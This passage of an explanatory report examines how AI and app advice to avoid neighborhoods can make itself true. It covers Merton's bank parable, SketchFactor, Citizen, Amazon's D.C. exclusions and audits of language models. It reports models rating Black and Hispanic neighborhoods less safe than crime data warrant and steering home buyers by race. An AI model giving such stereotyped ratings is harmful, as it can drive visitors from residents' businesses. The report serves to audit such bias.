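# How AI Advice to Avoid a Neighborhood Can Make Itself True, and How to Audit It

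## What self-confirming advice about a place is

Avoidance advice is any rating, warning, route or omission that leads people to stay away from a place. Guidebooks, hotel clerks and worried relatives have long given it, and safety apps, map software and chatbots now do too. If enough people avoid a neighborhood with a poor safety rating, its shops may lose trade and its streets may empty until the neighborhood fits the rating. A rating is self-confirming if it matches the facts partly because people acted on it. Sociologists, urban economists and criminologists have studied this problem, and recently so have computer scientists who test language models, the software that produces a chatbot's answers. Researchers have measured several steps of the process separately, but no study has yet followed the whole process for advice that comes from AI.

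### One street, four links

In an invented example, a street ten minutes' walk from a railway station has two bars, flats above the shops, and a café that stays open until eleven. A traveler staying nearby asks a chatbot where not to walk after dark, and the answer includes this street, so the traveler takes another road. Over the following months, many other people get similar advice and do the same. The café's last two hours no longer bring in enough to cover wages, so the owner starts closing at nine. The stretch between the bars and the station now has no lit windows and hardly anyone on it, and some residents who used to walk home that way take the bus. That winter, somebody robs a student there and a local news site covers it. The next version of the chatbot draws on that article and a few reviews that describe the street as dead at night.

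The story has four links. The first is the rating, which is whatever the system puts out about the place, such as a number, a color on a map, a sentence in a chat, or an unexplained route around the street. The second is behavior, meaning what visitors, home buyers, shopkeepers, police and others do in response. The third is the change in the place, here the dark café and the thin foot traffic. The fourth is the data for the next rating, meaning news stories, reviews, crime records and visit counts. When that data feeds into a new rating, the links form a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output changes the conditions or data behind its next output.

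A warning can make itself true even if no new data reaches the model. If the chatbot's developer had never updated the model, the café would still have closed early, and the old warning would still have fit the street better than it did before. New data determines whether the system repeats, strengthens or drops the warning.

Any link in this chain can also fail. Travelers may ignore the warning, or there may be too few of them to matter to the café, which relies on local customers. The robbery may not make the news. The story is easy to believe because each step sounds plausible, but all the steps together can still be unlikely. If each of the four links independently had a 60% chance of holding, all four would hold only about 13% of the time.

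### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named the general idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and gave its best-known illustration, a parable set in 1932. The Last National Bank is healthy, but one Wednesday, factory workers who have heard a rumor that it is insolvent line up to withdraw their money. The line frightens other depositors, who join it. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent, as the rumor claimed.

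For Merton, a self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. He called the result a "reign of error", since the person who made the prediction can point to the outcome as proof. He noted that this happens only in human affairs; a prediction about Halley's comet, for example, has no effect on its orbit. Some ratings of places also have no effect on what they describe, such as a flood map, which does not move the river. But a street's safety at night depends partly on how many people walk there, and a safety rating can change that number.

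Merton's main concern was race, and his example from the labor movement is closer to neighborhoods than his bank example is. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, found that employers facing a strike were among the few who would hire them. The unionists had therefore helped create the real strikebreaking they used to justify the exclusion. As evidence, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions had let Black workers in.

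In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) counts a prophecy as self-fulfilling only if at least some of the people involved misread what happened. They think the belief reflected the facts, when it had helped to make them. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but this doesn't count because they know it is a convention. The case of the traveler who returns a year later, sees the shutters down and concludes that the chatbot had been right does count. Biggs also relaxed Merton's condition that the belief begin as false. It may instead be arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have produced a different reality. This helps with places because there is often no clear answer to how safe a street was before anyone decided whether to use it.

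A rating can also be partly self-confirming. Suppose a street deserves a 6 out of 10 with its usual foot traffic but is rated 4, and the rating drives away enough visitors that the street then deserves a 5. The rating is still too low, but by one point instead of two.

A warning can also make itself false. Merton mentioned in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behavior so that the prediction fails. A warning might prompt the city to install better lighting, or it might keep so many people away that there is almost nobody left to rob. If reported robberies then fall, the warning looks mistaken, but it may still have had a large effect on the place.

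Merton used the bank run as a familiar example of a false belief that brings about the thing believed. He credited federal deposit insurance and other banking laws with ending the cycle. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended business around the 1929 crash, against 28 a year in the twelve years after the reforms. Later research reviewed by Biggs suggests that bank runs fit this pattern less well than Merton thought. Runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time, but there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, because large depositors had better information and kept their money in. Most of the banks that failed were already in worse shape than those that survived.

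Regulars and residents may be the street's equivalent of large depositors. They know the street far better than a visitor does, and if they keep coming, the café may survive the warning. The finding is also a reason to be cautious about blaming a bad rating for a neighborhood's later decline, since the neighborhood may have been declining anyway.

### Three cases that look alike

Suppose an analyst knows that a widely used system gave a neighborhood a poor safety rating two years ago, and that police record more crime there now than they did then. At least three histories are consistent with these facts.

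The rating may have been right all along. The neighborhood was dangerous or getting worse, the rating reflected that, and the crime figures would be the same if nobody had ever seen it. This is common. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) had seven language models rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in Chicago neighborhoods. All seven generally gave lower ratings where police had recorded more violent crime. Research on self-fulfilling prophecies in teaching has found something similar. Biggs reports that a teacher's false belief about a pupil can change the pupil's results, but most teachers' beliefs are roughly accurate to begin with.

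Or the rating may have changed the place, as on the street with the café. In that case the rise in crime is real, and some of it would not have happened without the warning.

Or the rating may have changed only the records. Suppose a police commander sees the poor rating and sends two extra patrols. The officers stop more people and write up more drug possession and trespassing. A person walking home faces the same risk as before, but the neighborhood's recorded crime total has gone up. It helps to distinguish discovered incidents, which police find because they are present, from reported incidents, which residents bring to them. Nguyen and Lin use this distinction to check their results, separating homicide, which almost always comes to light, from offenses such as narcotics and trespassing, whose numbers depend heavily on where officers go. This problem is best known from predictive policing,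 in which software uses past records to decide where to send patrols.

Under Biggs's definition, a change in the records alone is not a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the belief has to come true, not merely appear to. Such a change can still sustain a feedback loop, in which people's behavior directly changes the data and makes the next rating worse even though the place has stayed the same.

The three cases differ in what would have happened if the same place had received a better rating. If the rating was right all along, both the street and the records would be the same. If the rating changed the place, the street would be safer. If it changed the records, the street would be no safer, but fewer crimes would be on record. An analyst can't distinguish the last two cases from crime totals alone and needs a measure that doesn't depend on police presence, such as a survey of residents or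 a count of people on the pavement.

Most real neighborhoods probably have a mixture of these histories, so the useful question is how much of the change each one explains. Economic historians still disagree about this for redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages to whole neighborhoods marked as bad risks.

### Why avoidance differs from ordinary recommendation

Any kind of recommendation can reinforce itself. Biggs describes an experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts on a music site that showed users how often others had downloaded each song. When the researchers secretly reversed the popularity figures partway through, the least popular songs gained listeners and the most popular lost them. But the very best songs eventually climbed back, because some people still played them and liked them.

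Advice to avoid a place usually goes uncorrected because people who follow it don't find out whether it was right. Someone who follows a restaurant tip eats the meal and can judge the tip, but someone who follows a tip to stay off a street learns nothing about the street. A traveler who reaches the hotel safely by another road may credit the advice, even though they would almost certainly have arrived safely by the first street too.

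People who ignore the warning also learn little about whether it was right, because street crime is rare on any single walk. If the chance of a robbery were 1 in 50,000 per walk, someone who took the street every night for a year would have less than a 1% chance of being robbed. A year without a robbery would therefore be likely even if the street were several times more dangerous than its neighbors.

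People usually give up little by being cautious. Biggs makes this point about depositors, who lose little by withdrawing money from a sound bank but can lose everything by leaving it in a failing one, and who add to the danger by waiting for better evidence. Similarly, a traveler who values the inconvenience of a detour at one dollar and would pay $5,000 to avoid a robbery should take the detour whenever the direct route adds more than a 1 in 5,000 risk of robbery. Few streets are likely to be that much worse than the road next to them. But the traveler has only a warning, not a figure for the risk, and a vague warning makes it easy to imagine a risk that high. People can therefore act sensibly on very weak evidence, and a system can get high compliance without being accurate.

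The main harm falls on people who took no part in the conversation, such as the café owner, who may never learn what the chatbot tells others. The owner can read a bad review and reply to it, but when a warning in a private chat keeps customers away, the owner sees a slow evening without knowing why. The chatbot's developer also hears little about unnecessary warnings, because users who took a detour don't know it was unnecessary. Users who ran into trouble after a reassuring answer have reason to complain, which probably pushes developers toward answers that warn too much.

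### One answer for very many people

Hotel clerks also steer people away from streets for bad reasons, but their mistakes differ and so are spread over many streets. Suppose 200 visitors ask about a street, and each adviser has a 10% chance of wrongly warning them off. If they ask 200 separate advisers whose mistakes are independent, about 20 visitors stay away, and the number rarely falls outside 10 to 30. If they all ask the same system and get the same answer, nine streets in ten lose nobody and the tenth loses all 200. The average loss is 20 in both cases, but a café that can get by with 20 fewer passers-by may not get by with 200 fewer.

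A very large number of people now ask chatbots for information. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in late September, up from the 900 million that CTV News reported for late February. People were looking for information in 24% of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Tech Digest's report on a working paper by OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming. By November 2026, ChatGPT was handling about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's Adam Fry. None of these figures is specific to questions about where it is safe to walk, but if only one weekly user in 10,000 asked one, OpenAI's products alone would receive 120,000 a week.

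It is less certain that all those people would get the same answer. Nguyen and Lin found that adding a neighborhood's name to the question lowered the safety rating more in Chicago neighborhoods with a larger share of Black residents. The same was true in Los Angeles neighborhoods with a larger share of Hispanic residents. This happened in all seven models, which came from several developers, so a traveler who switches chatbots may not get an independent opinion. In Chicago they also tried ten versions of the question, with different wording, rating scales and personas, and the direction of the effect held wherever a model gave usable ratings. However, their prompts were all in English, and each was a single question with no earlier conversation. A chatbot that remembers its user might answer a nervous first-time visitor and a returning one differently, which the study does not test.

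## Apps and services that rate places for safety

Companies offered phone apps that advised people to avoid certain areas years before chatbots gave such advice. The early apps judged places openly, and the best-known of them drew public anger over race. Newer products are less open about it. Some apps send alerts about nearby crime and leave users to draw their own conclusions about the area, and some delivery and taxi services don't send vehicles to certain places.

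A service that silently excludes a place can turn away more visitors than an app that warns about it. The warning leaves the choice to the user, while the silent service never shows the place as an option. Suppose 200 visitors would otherwise walk down the same street. If three in ten heed a warning, the street loses 60 of them. If a map sends all 200 another way without comment, the street loses everyone except the few who already know it, and the rest don't object because they don't know it was left out.

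### Walking directions with a crime threshold

On January 3, 2012, Microsoft received a US patent for software that plans walking routes. The patent, *Pedestrian route production* (Tashev, Black and colleagues, 2012; full text on Google Patents), gives unsafe neighborhoods and harsh weather as examples of what a walker has to deal with. The software gathers information, including maps, weather, the user's past walks, crime statistics and demographic information, and turns it into directions. In one example, a man is walking home on a day when his calendar shows his daughter's recital, so the software looks for the fastest way through neighborhoods with violent crime "below a certain threshold".

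A threshold can turn a small difference in the data into a large difference in foot traffic. If the cutoff were 10 violent crimes a year per 1,000 residents, the software would route walkers through a neighborhood at 9.9 but not through one at 10.1, although nobody on foot could tell the two apart. The inventors' software may also consider whether the user has cared about safe neighborhoods before or has tended to avoid particular areas, so someone who has kept away from a district for a year could get directions that avoid it too.

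The patent also covers advertising, with the software changing a route to take the walker past a business that has paid for it. A street of small shops that don't advertise could therefore lose walkers both because of its crime figures and because a competitor paid to have them routed past its own shop.

The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, criticized the patent in 2013, drawing on the geographer Jim Thatcher. Thatcher objected that outsiders couldn't know what the demographic information was for. The software might, for instance, compare an area's median income with the user's and predict that the user wouldn't want to go there. He called the likely result "teleological redlining", meaning that the software's design keeps users from ever coming across certain places. The ACLU also described most of the loop that this report follows, in which lost foot traffic harms businesses and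 that worsens the area's reputation. It presented the loop as a hypothetical, without measurements, and Thatcher acknowledged that Microsoft might never put the technology into a product.

### Ghetto Tracker and SketchFactor

Ghetto Tracker, a website that opened in 2013, didn't use crime statistics. It asked locals and people familiar with an area to rate which parts of town were safe and which were "ghetto, or unsafe", according to Digital Trends' *This unintentionally racist app wants to show you where the nicer side*. People familiar with an area can include those who live there and those who have only heard about it from a nearby suburb, and a rating alone doesn't show which group it came from. If outsiders give most of the ratings, the score may mainly measure place stigma, a bad reputation attached to a place's name beyond what measured conditions justify.

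After a few days of bad publicity, the operators renamed the site Good Part of Town, replaced the white family on the homepage with a Black one, and removed the word "ghetto". They did not change whose opinions the site used. They took it down within days of its launch, though Digital Trends later found a forum with mostly empty folders under the new name. The creator denied any racist intent and said the site was meant to work like asking a friend whether a hotel was in a good area. Travelers do want that kind of advice, but a friend knows who is asking, and the traveler can ask the friend to explain the answer.

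SketchFactor, a phone app from 2014, let users pin reports to a map as crime, catcall, racial profiling, bizarre discovery or strange encounter. Other users' votes gave each report a score from 1 to 5. Business Insider's *There's An App That Directs You Away From Sketchy Areas* describes a report of a "hairy guy leering" that scored 3 and one of a man asking for a lap dance that scored 5. Users could ask for directions that avoided the pins. The app also combined these reports with crime data, according to the property news site Inman.

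SketchFactor let its users decide what "sketchy" meant. Scripps News' *Neighborhood App SketchFactor Responds To Racism Complaints* quoted the company's explanation: "To you, it may mean dangerous. To someone else, it may mean weird." As a result, odd sights and crimes were rated on the same scale, as The Awl's *"Sketch" Is a Lie* pointed out. The racial profiling reports show the problem best. If police keep stopping a young Black man at one corner and he reports it, his report is true and useful to other people whom the police are likely to stop there. For everyone else, it is one more pin on a sketchy corner, and the people who then stay away are mostly people the police would have left alone. Users could filter the map by heading, but only those who did would see the difference.

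SketchFactor launched on the iPhone first, so people with other phones could not report or vote at first. The number of pins on a street also depends partly on how many app users walk there. If two streets had the same number of unpleasant encounters but one had five times as many app users, that street would collect roughly five times as many pins. This could make a wealthy area look worse than a poor one. The poor area would get fewer reports, but a larger share of them would probably come from people passing through, who are more likely than residents to find ordinary things there strange.

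The crime data also varied by city. According to Scripps, the New York Daily News noted that New York offered no comprehensive digital crime database, so the scores there rested on user reports alone. A 4 in New York therefore measured something different from a 4 in a city with open police records, and users could not tell this from the number. Property sites later had to decide whether to show crime data, and some removed it.

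Allison McGuire, one of the founders, said the app grew out of friends' accounts of muggings and racial profiling, including one friend's account of being stopped and frisked four times for no reason. McGuire wanted people to be able to report racism against them, and thought the data could also help high-risk neighborhoods by documenting their problems. The company said it had consulted dozens of community groups, and McGuire told Vice that one partner was the Million Hoodies Movement for Justice, which works on racial profiling. But Sam Biddle of the gossip site Valleywag headlined his post "Smiling Young White People Make App for Avoiding Black Neighborhoods". The Chicago Defender, a Black newspaper, objected that the ratings depended on the personal views of Americans, who have a history of hiding racism behind words like "dangerous". Vice complained that avoiding people does nothing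 to build understanding or safety.

Most of the criticism came on or before launch day, so critics were predicting what the app would do. Scripps looked at 100 reports and found seven that mentioned race. That doesn't settle much, because people who fear a street because of who lives there can report it without giving that reason. McGuire's friend makes a good argument for a map of police stops, but a much weaker one for including those stops in a general score that sends everyone else away.

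### Alert apps in Atlanta

Alert apps mostly don't score neighborhoods, so users judge for themselves how safe an area is. *Building the Beloved Community* (Chordia, 2024), a doctoral dissertation, examines how they do this with Citizen, an app launched in 2016 as Vigilante. Apple banned Vigilante from its app store over the app's potential to incite violence, and the company behind it brought it back as Citizen in 2017. By January 2022 it covered 60 cities or metropolitan areas.

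Citizen's software monitors police and fire radio and picks out keywords. An employee then writes a short notice, which the app may send to people nearby. Much of that radio traffic starts when someone decides to call 911, so it reflects the caller's judgment. One user wondered whether a reported car thief might have been a Black person looking into their own car. Another remembered the app reporting a police drill as a shooting between two groups. Chordia's team also saw alerts about a stuck elevator with someone inside and about a small brush fire that had been out for nine hours. The company's only income at the time was a subscription under which staff watch over the user remotely, so it did better when its users were worried. A button to buy the subscription floated over every screen.

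Chordia and colleagues interviewed 15 Atlanta users of the app in 2021 and 2022. Almost all had begun to avoid parts of the city. Five had changed where they walked at night, and two had changed which businesses they went to. Two said the app had influenced where they would buy a house. The areas they named included Mechanicsville, a vibrant and mostly Black community in the 1950s, and Castleberry Hill, which has one of the highest concentrations of Black-owned land and businesses in the country. One user had stopped going to the Castleberry art walk.

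These interviews are direct evidence for the second link of the loop, from rating to behavior, in a place where losing visitors would hurt Black-owned businesses. But they are 15 people's own accounts, with no comparison group. Only three of the 15 were Black, and eleven of the first twelve came through Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods where people already talk about crime. Chordia didn't measure visitor numbers or sales in Castleberry Hill, so it's unknown whether people avoided the area enough for any shop to notice.

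A second study interviewed 16 people who lived or worked in "Jackson Grove," Chordia's pseudonym for a historically Black part of southeastern Atlanta with about 3,000 people, where white residents are now the largest group. All 16 already had what criminologists call a dysfunctional fear of crime, a worry that lowers their quality of life. One said that hearing about gunshots every night made them not want to go outside at 6 p.m. Others found the posts reassuring because they showed that neighbors were watching out for each other. A longtime resident recalled that when the neighborhood was mostly Black and far from affluent, police weren't patrolling it and people had to warn one another. That need for warnings is a better argument for alert apps than any in their marketing, and it applies much more to residents than to visitors.

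Chordia showed design ideas to 64 people across the United States with the same kind of fear. Respondents expected one of them, a map that colored incidents by how threatening they were, to improve their lives slightly (3.4 on a scale where 3 meant no effect). Yet 42% thought the map would make them more worried, and only 30% thought it would make them less worried. Monthly updates from officials about closed cases reduced expected worry the most. Chordia cautioned that the map could harm the places people used it to avoid, because fewer people would be around to keep an informal watch. Chordia based this warning on earlier research on neighborhoods, not on the Atlanta data.

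Nextdoor and Amazon's Neighbors app also carry warnings, in posts by residents. Studies that Chordia reviews found that discussions of "suspicious" behavior on Nextdoor and neighborhood mailing lists could lead to more policing and surveillance of people of color. Visitors see similar remarks in Airbnb guests' safety reviews. Women's safety maps are another kind of warning. In a 2010 research project by Blom and colleagues, women used a phone app to label places as safe or unsafe. These labels are as subjective as the word "sketchy", but they can capture harassment that nobody reported to the police, which a map of recorded crime would miss.

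### Services that skip areas

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was open to riders in 14 cities by early September 2026, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). On October 27, Waymo (2026) announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five cities and pointed riders to its service area maps. Anyone can use these maps to check whether a street is in the service area, but the maps don't show why the boundary runs where it does. Demand, road layout, local rules and worries about crime could all produce the same boundary.

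In June 2025, people set several Waymo cars on fire in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. Waymo temporarily disabled its cars' ability to drive into downtown but kept operating elsewhere in the region, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood*. A spokesman told Fortune (2025) that the company did this "out of an abundance of caution". Because the pause was public and followed a specific event, people could tell when the reason for it had passed. Low safety scores don't usually come with a public explanation tied to a specific event.

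Amazon's deliveries in Washington, D.C., are the clearest case of alleged silent exclusion. In June 2022 the company stopped using its own trucks for Prime orders in two ZIP codes east of the Anacostia River, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*. Both ZIP codes are majority Black, and their roughly 48,000 Prime members kept paying full price. The year before the change, more than 72% of Prime packages in the two wards arrived within two days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits*. The office also alleges that when customers complained about slow deliveries, Amazon led them to believe the delays were a coincidence.

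Amazon says that people had targeted drivers delivering its packages there, that it acted only to protect them, and that customers see an expected delivery date before they pay. ABC News' *Lawsuit* reports that third-party carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service made the deliveries instead. Attorney General Brian Schwalb didn't dispute Amazon's right to change its operations, but he objected in Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* (2024) that the company had done so covertly.

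Slower parcels alone are unlikely to empty a neighborhood. The more serious problem is that Amazon, like a traveler who takes a detour, no longer learns from its own drivers whether the place is still dangerous. UPS and Postal Service drivers kept delivering to the same addresses, so their incident records would be one way to check whether Amazon's reason still holds.

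## How language models judge whether a neighborhood is safe

A SketchFactor user could tap a pin and read why somebody had put it there. A chatbot's warning often has no such record. A language model learns from a vast amount of text which words tend to occur together, and its answer about a neighborhood can draw on crime reporting, travel guides and forum arguments. Even the developer can't look up which texts led to a particular warning, so researchers have to change one part of the question at a time and measure how much the answer changes.

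### Name and location

Nguyen and Lin asked each model "How safe is it to walk alone at night in" each of the 77 official community areas of Chicago and 109 residential neighborhoods of Los Angeles. They told it to reply with one whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). One version of the question gave only the neighborhood's latitude and longitude, another only its name, and a third both. Coordinates identify a place as precisely as a name does, so a model that worked from something like a map of risk should give similar ratings either way.

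Nguyen and Lin calculated each rating by averaging the ten possible answers, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model put 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, its rating was 4.4. This method catches differences that whole numbers hide, but it works only with models whose probabilities outsiders can see, so they chose seven such models. These were two small Llama models from Meta, two Qwen models from Alibaba, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V4, the only one from 2026. The set includes no models from Anthropic or Google and none of OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-6 models.

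Given only coordinates, six of the seven models rated every part of Chicago almost the same. The standard deviation of each model's ratings, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, was between 0.01 and 0.13 points, compared with 0.20 to 1.67 when the model was given names. The exception was GPT-4o, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 0.67 points with coordinates alone, a little under half the 1.49 with names. Larger models can evidently make some use of coordinates.

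A travel app's safety ratings therefore depend heavily on whether it sends the model a neighborhood's coordinates or its name. If the app sends one of the smaller models a pair of coordinates, it gets roughly the same number for a quiet suburb and for the most violent part of the city. If it sends the name, the answer is based on whatever the model has learned to associate with that name.

### Crime and the people who live there

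Much of what the models associate with a neighborhood's name is correct. Nguyen and Lin ranked the neighborhoods by the models' ratings and by violent crimes per 1,000 residents in police records, then compared the two orders. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two orders were exactly reversed, and 0 would mean no relation. The table gives each model's correlation, along with the gap they found in Los Angeles between neighborhoods with similar crime but different shares of Hispanic residents.

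| Model | Correlation with violent crime, Chicago | Correlation with violent crime, Los Angeles | Points lower for the more Hispanic neighborhood, Los Angeles pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.58 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.38 | −0.12 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.51 | −0.38 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.65 | −0.57 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | −0.73 | 1.87 |
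| DeepSeek V4 | −0.78 | −0.70 | 2.30 |

Only Qwen2.5 7B's judgments in Los Angeles failed to track crime clearly. GPT-4o's and DeepSeek V4's tracked it best in both cities, but these two models also had the widest gaps in the last column. A developer who picks the most accurate model on this list therefore also gets a large penalty for Hispanic neighborhoods.

These crime rates are a rough measure of safety. The Los Angeles count includes violence between partners, which usually happens indoors and has little bearing on a stranger's risk on the street. Dividing by residents also overstates the risk to each person in a downtown with many visitors and few residents. A model's judgments could differ from these figures for good reasons, so an imperfect correlation alone doesn't prove a mistake.

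It is harder to tell whether a model lowers its rating for a Black or Hispanic neighborhood by more than crime there would justify, and the Chicago data can't show this. The share of Black residents and the violent crime rate correlate at 0.75 across the city, so a model that responded only to crime would give similar ratings to one that responded only to race. Nguyen and Lin tried to separate the two by pairing areas with similar violent crime rates, one with at least 40% Black residents and the other with at most 25%. Because the city is so segregated, they found only eight such pairs, too few to show a clear difference for any model.

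In Los Angeles, where neighborhoods range from 4% to 92% Hispanic and the Hispanic share is less closely tied to crime, the researchers could make 28 pairs of one neighborhood that was at least 50% Hispanic and one that was at most 25%. The violent crime rates within a pair differed by about 9 per 1,000 residents on average. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighborhood lower, by 0.18 to 2.30 points. When the models had only the coordinates, the gap nearly disappeared for six of them.

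Llama 3.2 3B's small gap isn't evidence of fairness, because its ratings hardly differ between neighborhoods. At the other end, DeepSeek V4's average penalty of 2.3 points would lower a neighborhood's rating from 6 to 3.7. An app that hides every area scoring under 5 would then never show that neighborhood to its users.

The pairs have similar crime but different incomes, so poverty could explain some of the gap. Nguyen and Lin ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor with the others held equal. For two Los Angeles neighborhoods with the same crime rate and income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini rates the second 1.14 points lower, DeepSeek V4 1.35 points lower and Qwen2.5 14B 1.62 points lower. For GPT-4o-mini, this difference is about as large as the effect of crime between the city's safest and most dangerous neighborhoods.

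The models might be responding to a real danger that the crime figures miss. If residents of heavily Hispanic neighborhoods report fewer of the crimes against them, perhaps because some fear contact with the authorities, the true risk there would be higher than the records show. Poor lighting or fast traffic might also make some of these streets worse at night without appearing in crime statistics. But to explain the full penalty for GPT-4o-mini, these hidden differences would have to matter about as much as the entire measured range of violent crime in the city. That seems unlikely, though the study can't rule out that they explain part of the penalty.

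### Violence or policing

Recorded crime depends partly on where officers go, so a model trained on reports of it could reproduce a police department's priorities. To test this, Nguyen and Lin used the distinction between reported and discovered incidents to sort Chicago's records into four groups: homicide, other violent crime, property crime, and offenses that officers mostly find themselves. They then tested which group the ratings follow when the others are held constant.

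Among Chicago areas with similar rates of officer-found offenses, every model gave lower safety ratings to those with more homicides. Among areas with similar homicide rates, a higher rate of officer-found offenses had no consistent effect. The two rates are hard to separate in Chicago, where they correlate at 0.89. In Los Angeles they correlate at only 0.18, and the result there was the same for all seven models. The Los Angeles comparison is limited, though, because the city keeps drug and vice arrests in a separate dataset, leaving an officer-found group that is small and mostly trespassing.

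This makes it less likely that patrol patterns alone produce the poor ratings. The ratings may still be biased, because GPT-4o-mini, at least, rated Chicago's largely Black South and West Sides lower than their homicide rates would predict. The evidence also doesn't show what caused the violence. If earlier avoidance had emptied a neighborhood's streets and made them more dangerous, a low rating would match real homicides.

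One guess is that newspapers report almost every killing but hardly any trespassing arrests, so models have far more text about killings to learn from. If so, news coverage feeds back into the rating more than police databases do.

### Moving the name and stating the crime rate

Two further experiments, both on GPT-4o-mini alone, show how strongly a neighborhood's rating depends on its name. In one, Nguyen and Lin assigned every neighborhood to the wrong city. For example, they asked about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", although Englewood is on Chicago's South Side. The ratings barely changed, and the neighborhoods kept nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.89 in both directions. That order still followed the crime rates of the city the names came from. The model may have treated the wrong city as a mistake and answered about the real Englewood, as a person might, but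 even then the name outweighed the stated location.

In the other, they told the model how the neighborhood's crime rate ranked within its city. This is the obvious fix for a developer to try, since it gives the model a fact to use in place of reputation. In Chicago, the link between the name's effect and the share of Black residents weakened from −0.50 to −0.33 but didn't disappear. In Los Angeles, the link with the share of Hispanic residents didn't weaken, going from −0.59 to −0.68. Even with the crime rank in the question, GPT-4o-mini gave neighborhoods with larger shares of Hispanic residents lower ratings than their crime rates warranted.

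Hiding a neighborhood's name removes the bias but also the accuracy. Given only coordinates, most of the models rate Hispanic and non-Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles alike because they rate every neighborhood alike. A traveler who asks about the most violent area in the city would get the same middling number as one who asks about the safest. These questions reveal no separate knowledge of crime that a developer could keep while removing the stereotype.

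The same problem can occur when a description doesn't name the neighborhood. Simhadri gave Llama 3.1 8B 2,000 descriptions of real census tracts, small areas used by the US census, and asked for a crime risk score from 1 to 10. Among high-income tracts, Black neighborhoods scored four points higher on average than White neighborhoods with identical descriptions. Nearly all low-income tracts scored close to the top of the scale, regardless of race. The study tested only one small model, so the size of the gap may differ in others.

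The penalty may be worse in larger models. Nguyen and Lin tested how well each model could locate neighborhoods within a city and tell real names from invented ones, such as "Ferncroft Heights". Models that did better tended to show a stronger link between the effect of a neighborhood's name and its share of Black or Hispanic residents. A model with no information about a neighborhood has no stereotype to apply to it. But the evidence for a trend is thin. It comes from seven models, and only one of the four correlations, for location knowledge in Los Angeles, is statistically significant, so extrapolating to the newest models would be a guess.

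### Ratings from photographs

Some systems rate a street from a picture instead of a name. This keeps the neighborhood's reputation from affecting the rating, at least when nothing in the picture identifies the place, but the rating still depends on whose perceptions the model has learned. ICPSR's *Detecting biases in GenAI models' perceptions of urban neighborhoods* (2026) summarizes a study in which Bollen, Higton and Sands showed street photographs of Detroit to several leading models, 800 people from across the United States and more than 2,400 Detroit residents. All of them rated how wealthy, safe and disorderly each place looked. The models' ratings were close to the average American's but much less close to those of Detroit residents.

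Across the 85 photographs, the safety ratings from GPT-4o, the model that did best, correlated at about 0.8 with the national sample's ratings and about 0.6 with the residents'. For disorder, the correlation with residents' ratings was only 0.16. Telling the model to answer as a Detroit resident didn't help. A traveler who asks such a system about a street in Detroit gets roughly the opinion a stranger elsewhere in the country would form from the photo.

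However, GPT-4o rated night-time safety clearly higher than residents did in about half of the photographs and clearly lower in only 1%. This doesn't contradict the Los Angeles results, where the input was a name and the comparison was with recorded crime, but it is a reason not to assume that every model rating errs toward caution. A system that rates from photographs may miss dangers that residents know about.

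A street's rating can also change with the photograph. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, had models score repeated Google Street View images of unchanged streets in five US cities. A new photograph alone moved a street's score about two-thirds as far as the typical gap between two streets in the same city. If two streets typically differ by 0.9 points, an unchanged street's score would typically move by 0.6 from one photograph to the next. All the models also gave worse scores to poorer-quality images.

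Someone checking whether a poor rating has come true might compare a street's score this year with its score three years ago, but Tan's result means that a single pair of images can suggest a decline that never happened. Tan also found that streets photographed in the same campaign share part of their error, so averaging over a whole neighborhood doesn't remove the problem if one camera car covered all of it on one dull afternoon.

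### Who is asking

Models can also recommend different neighborhoods to different people. Steering means directing home seekers toward or away from areas because of race or another protected trait, which US fair housing law forbids estate agents to do. *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) audited GPT-4 and found steering. A later audit built on its method to test more models in fewer cities.

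In that audit, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven models played a real estate agent recommending five zip codes to a buyer moving from out of state. The question described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or left race out. Some versions added a wish, such as a quiet area with good schools for a family that values safety. Others also told the model to work out the buyer's priorities first. The researchers repeated each combination 20 times in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, then checked whether a zip code was more likely to be recommended when more of its residents were of the buyer's race.

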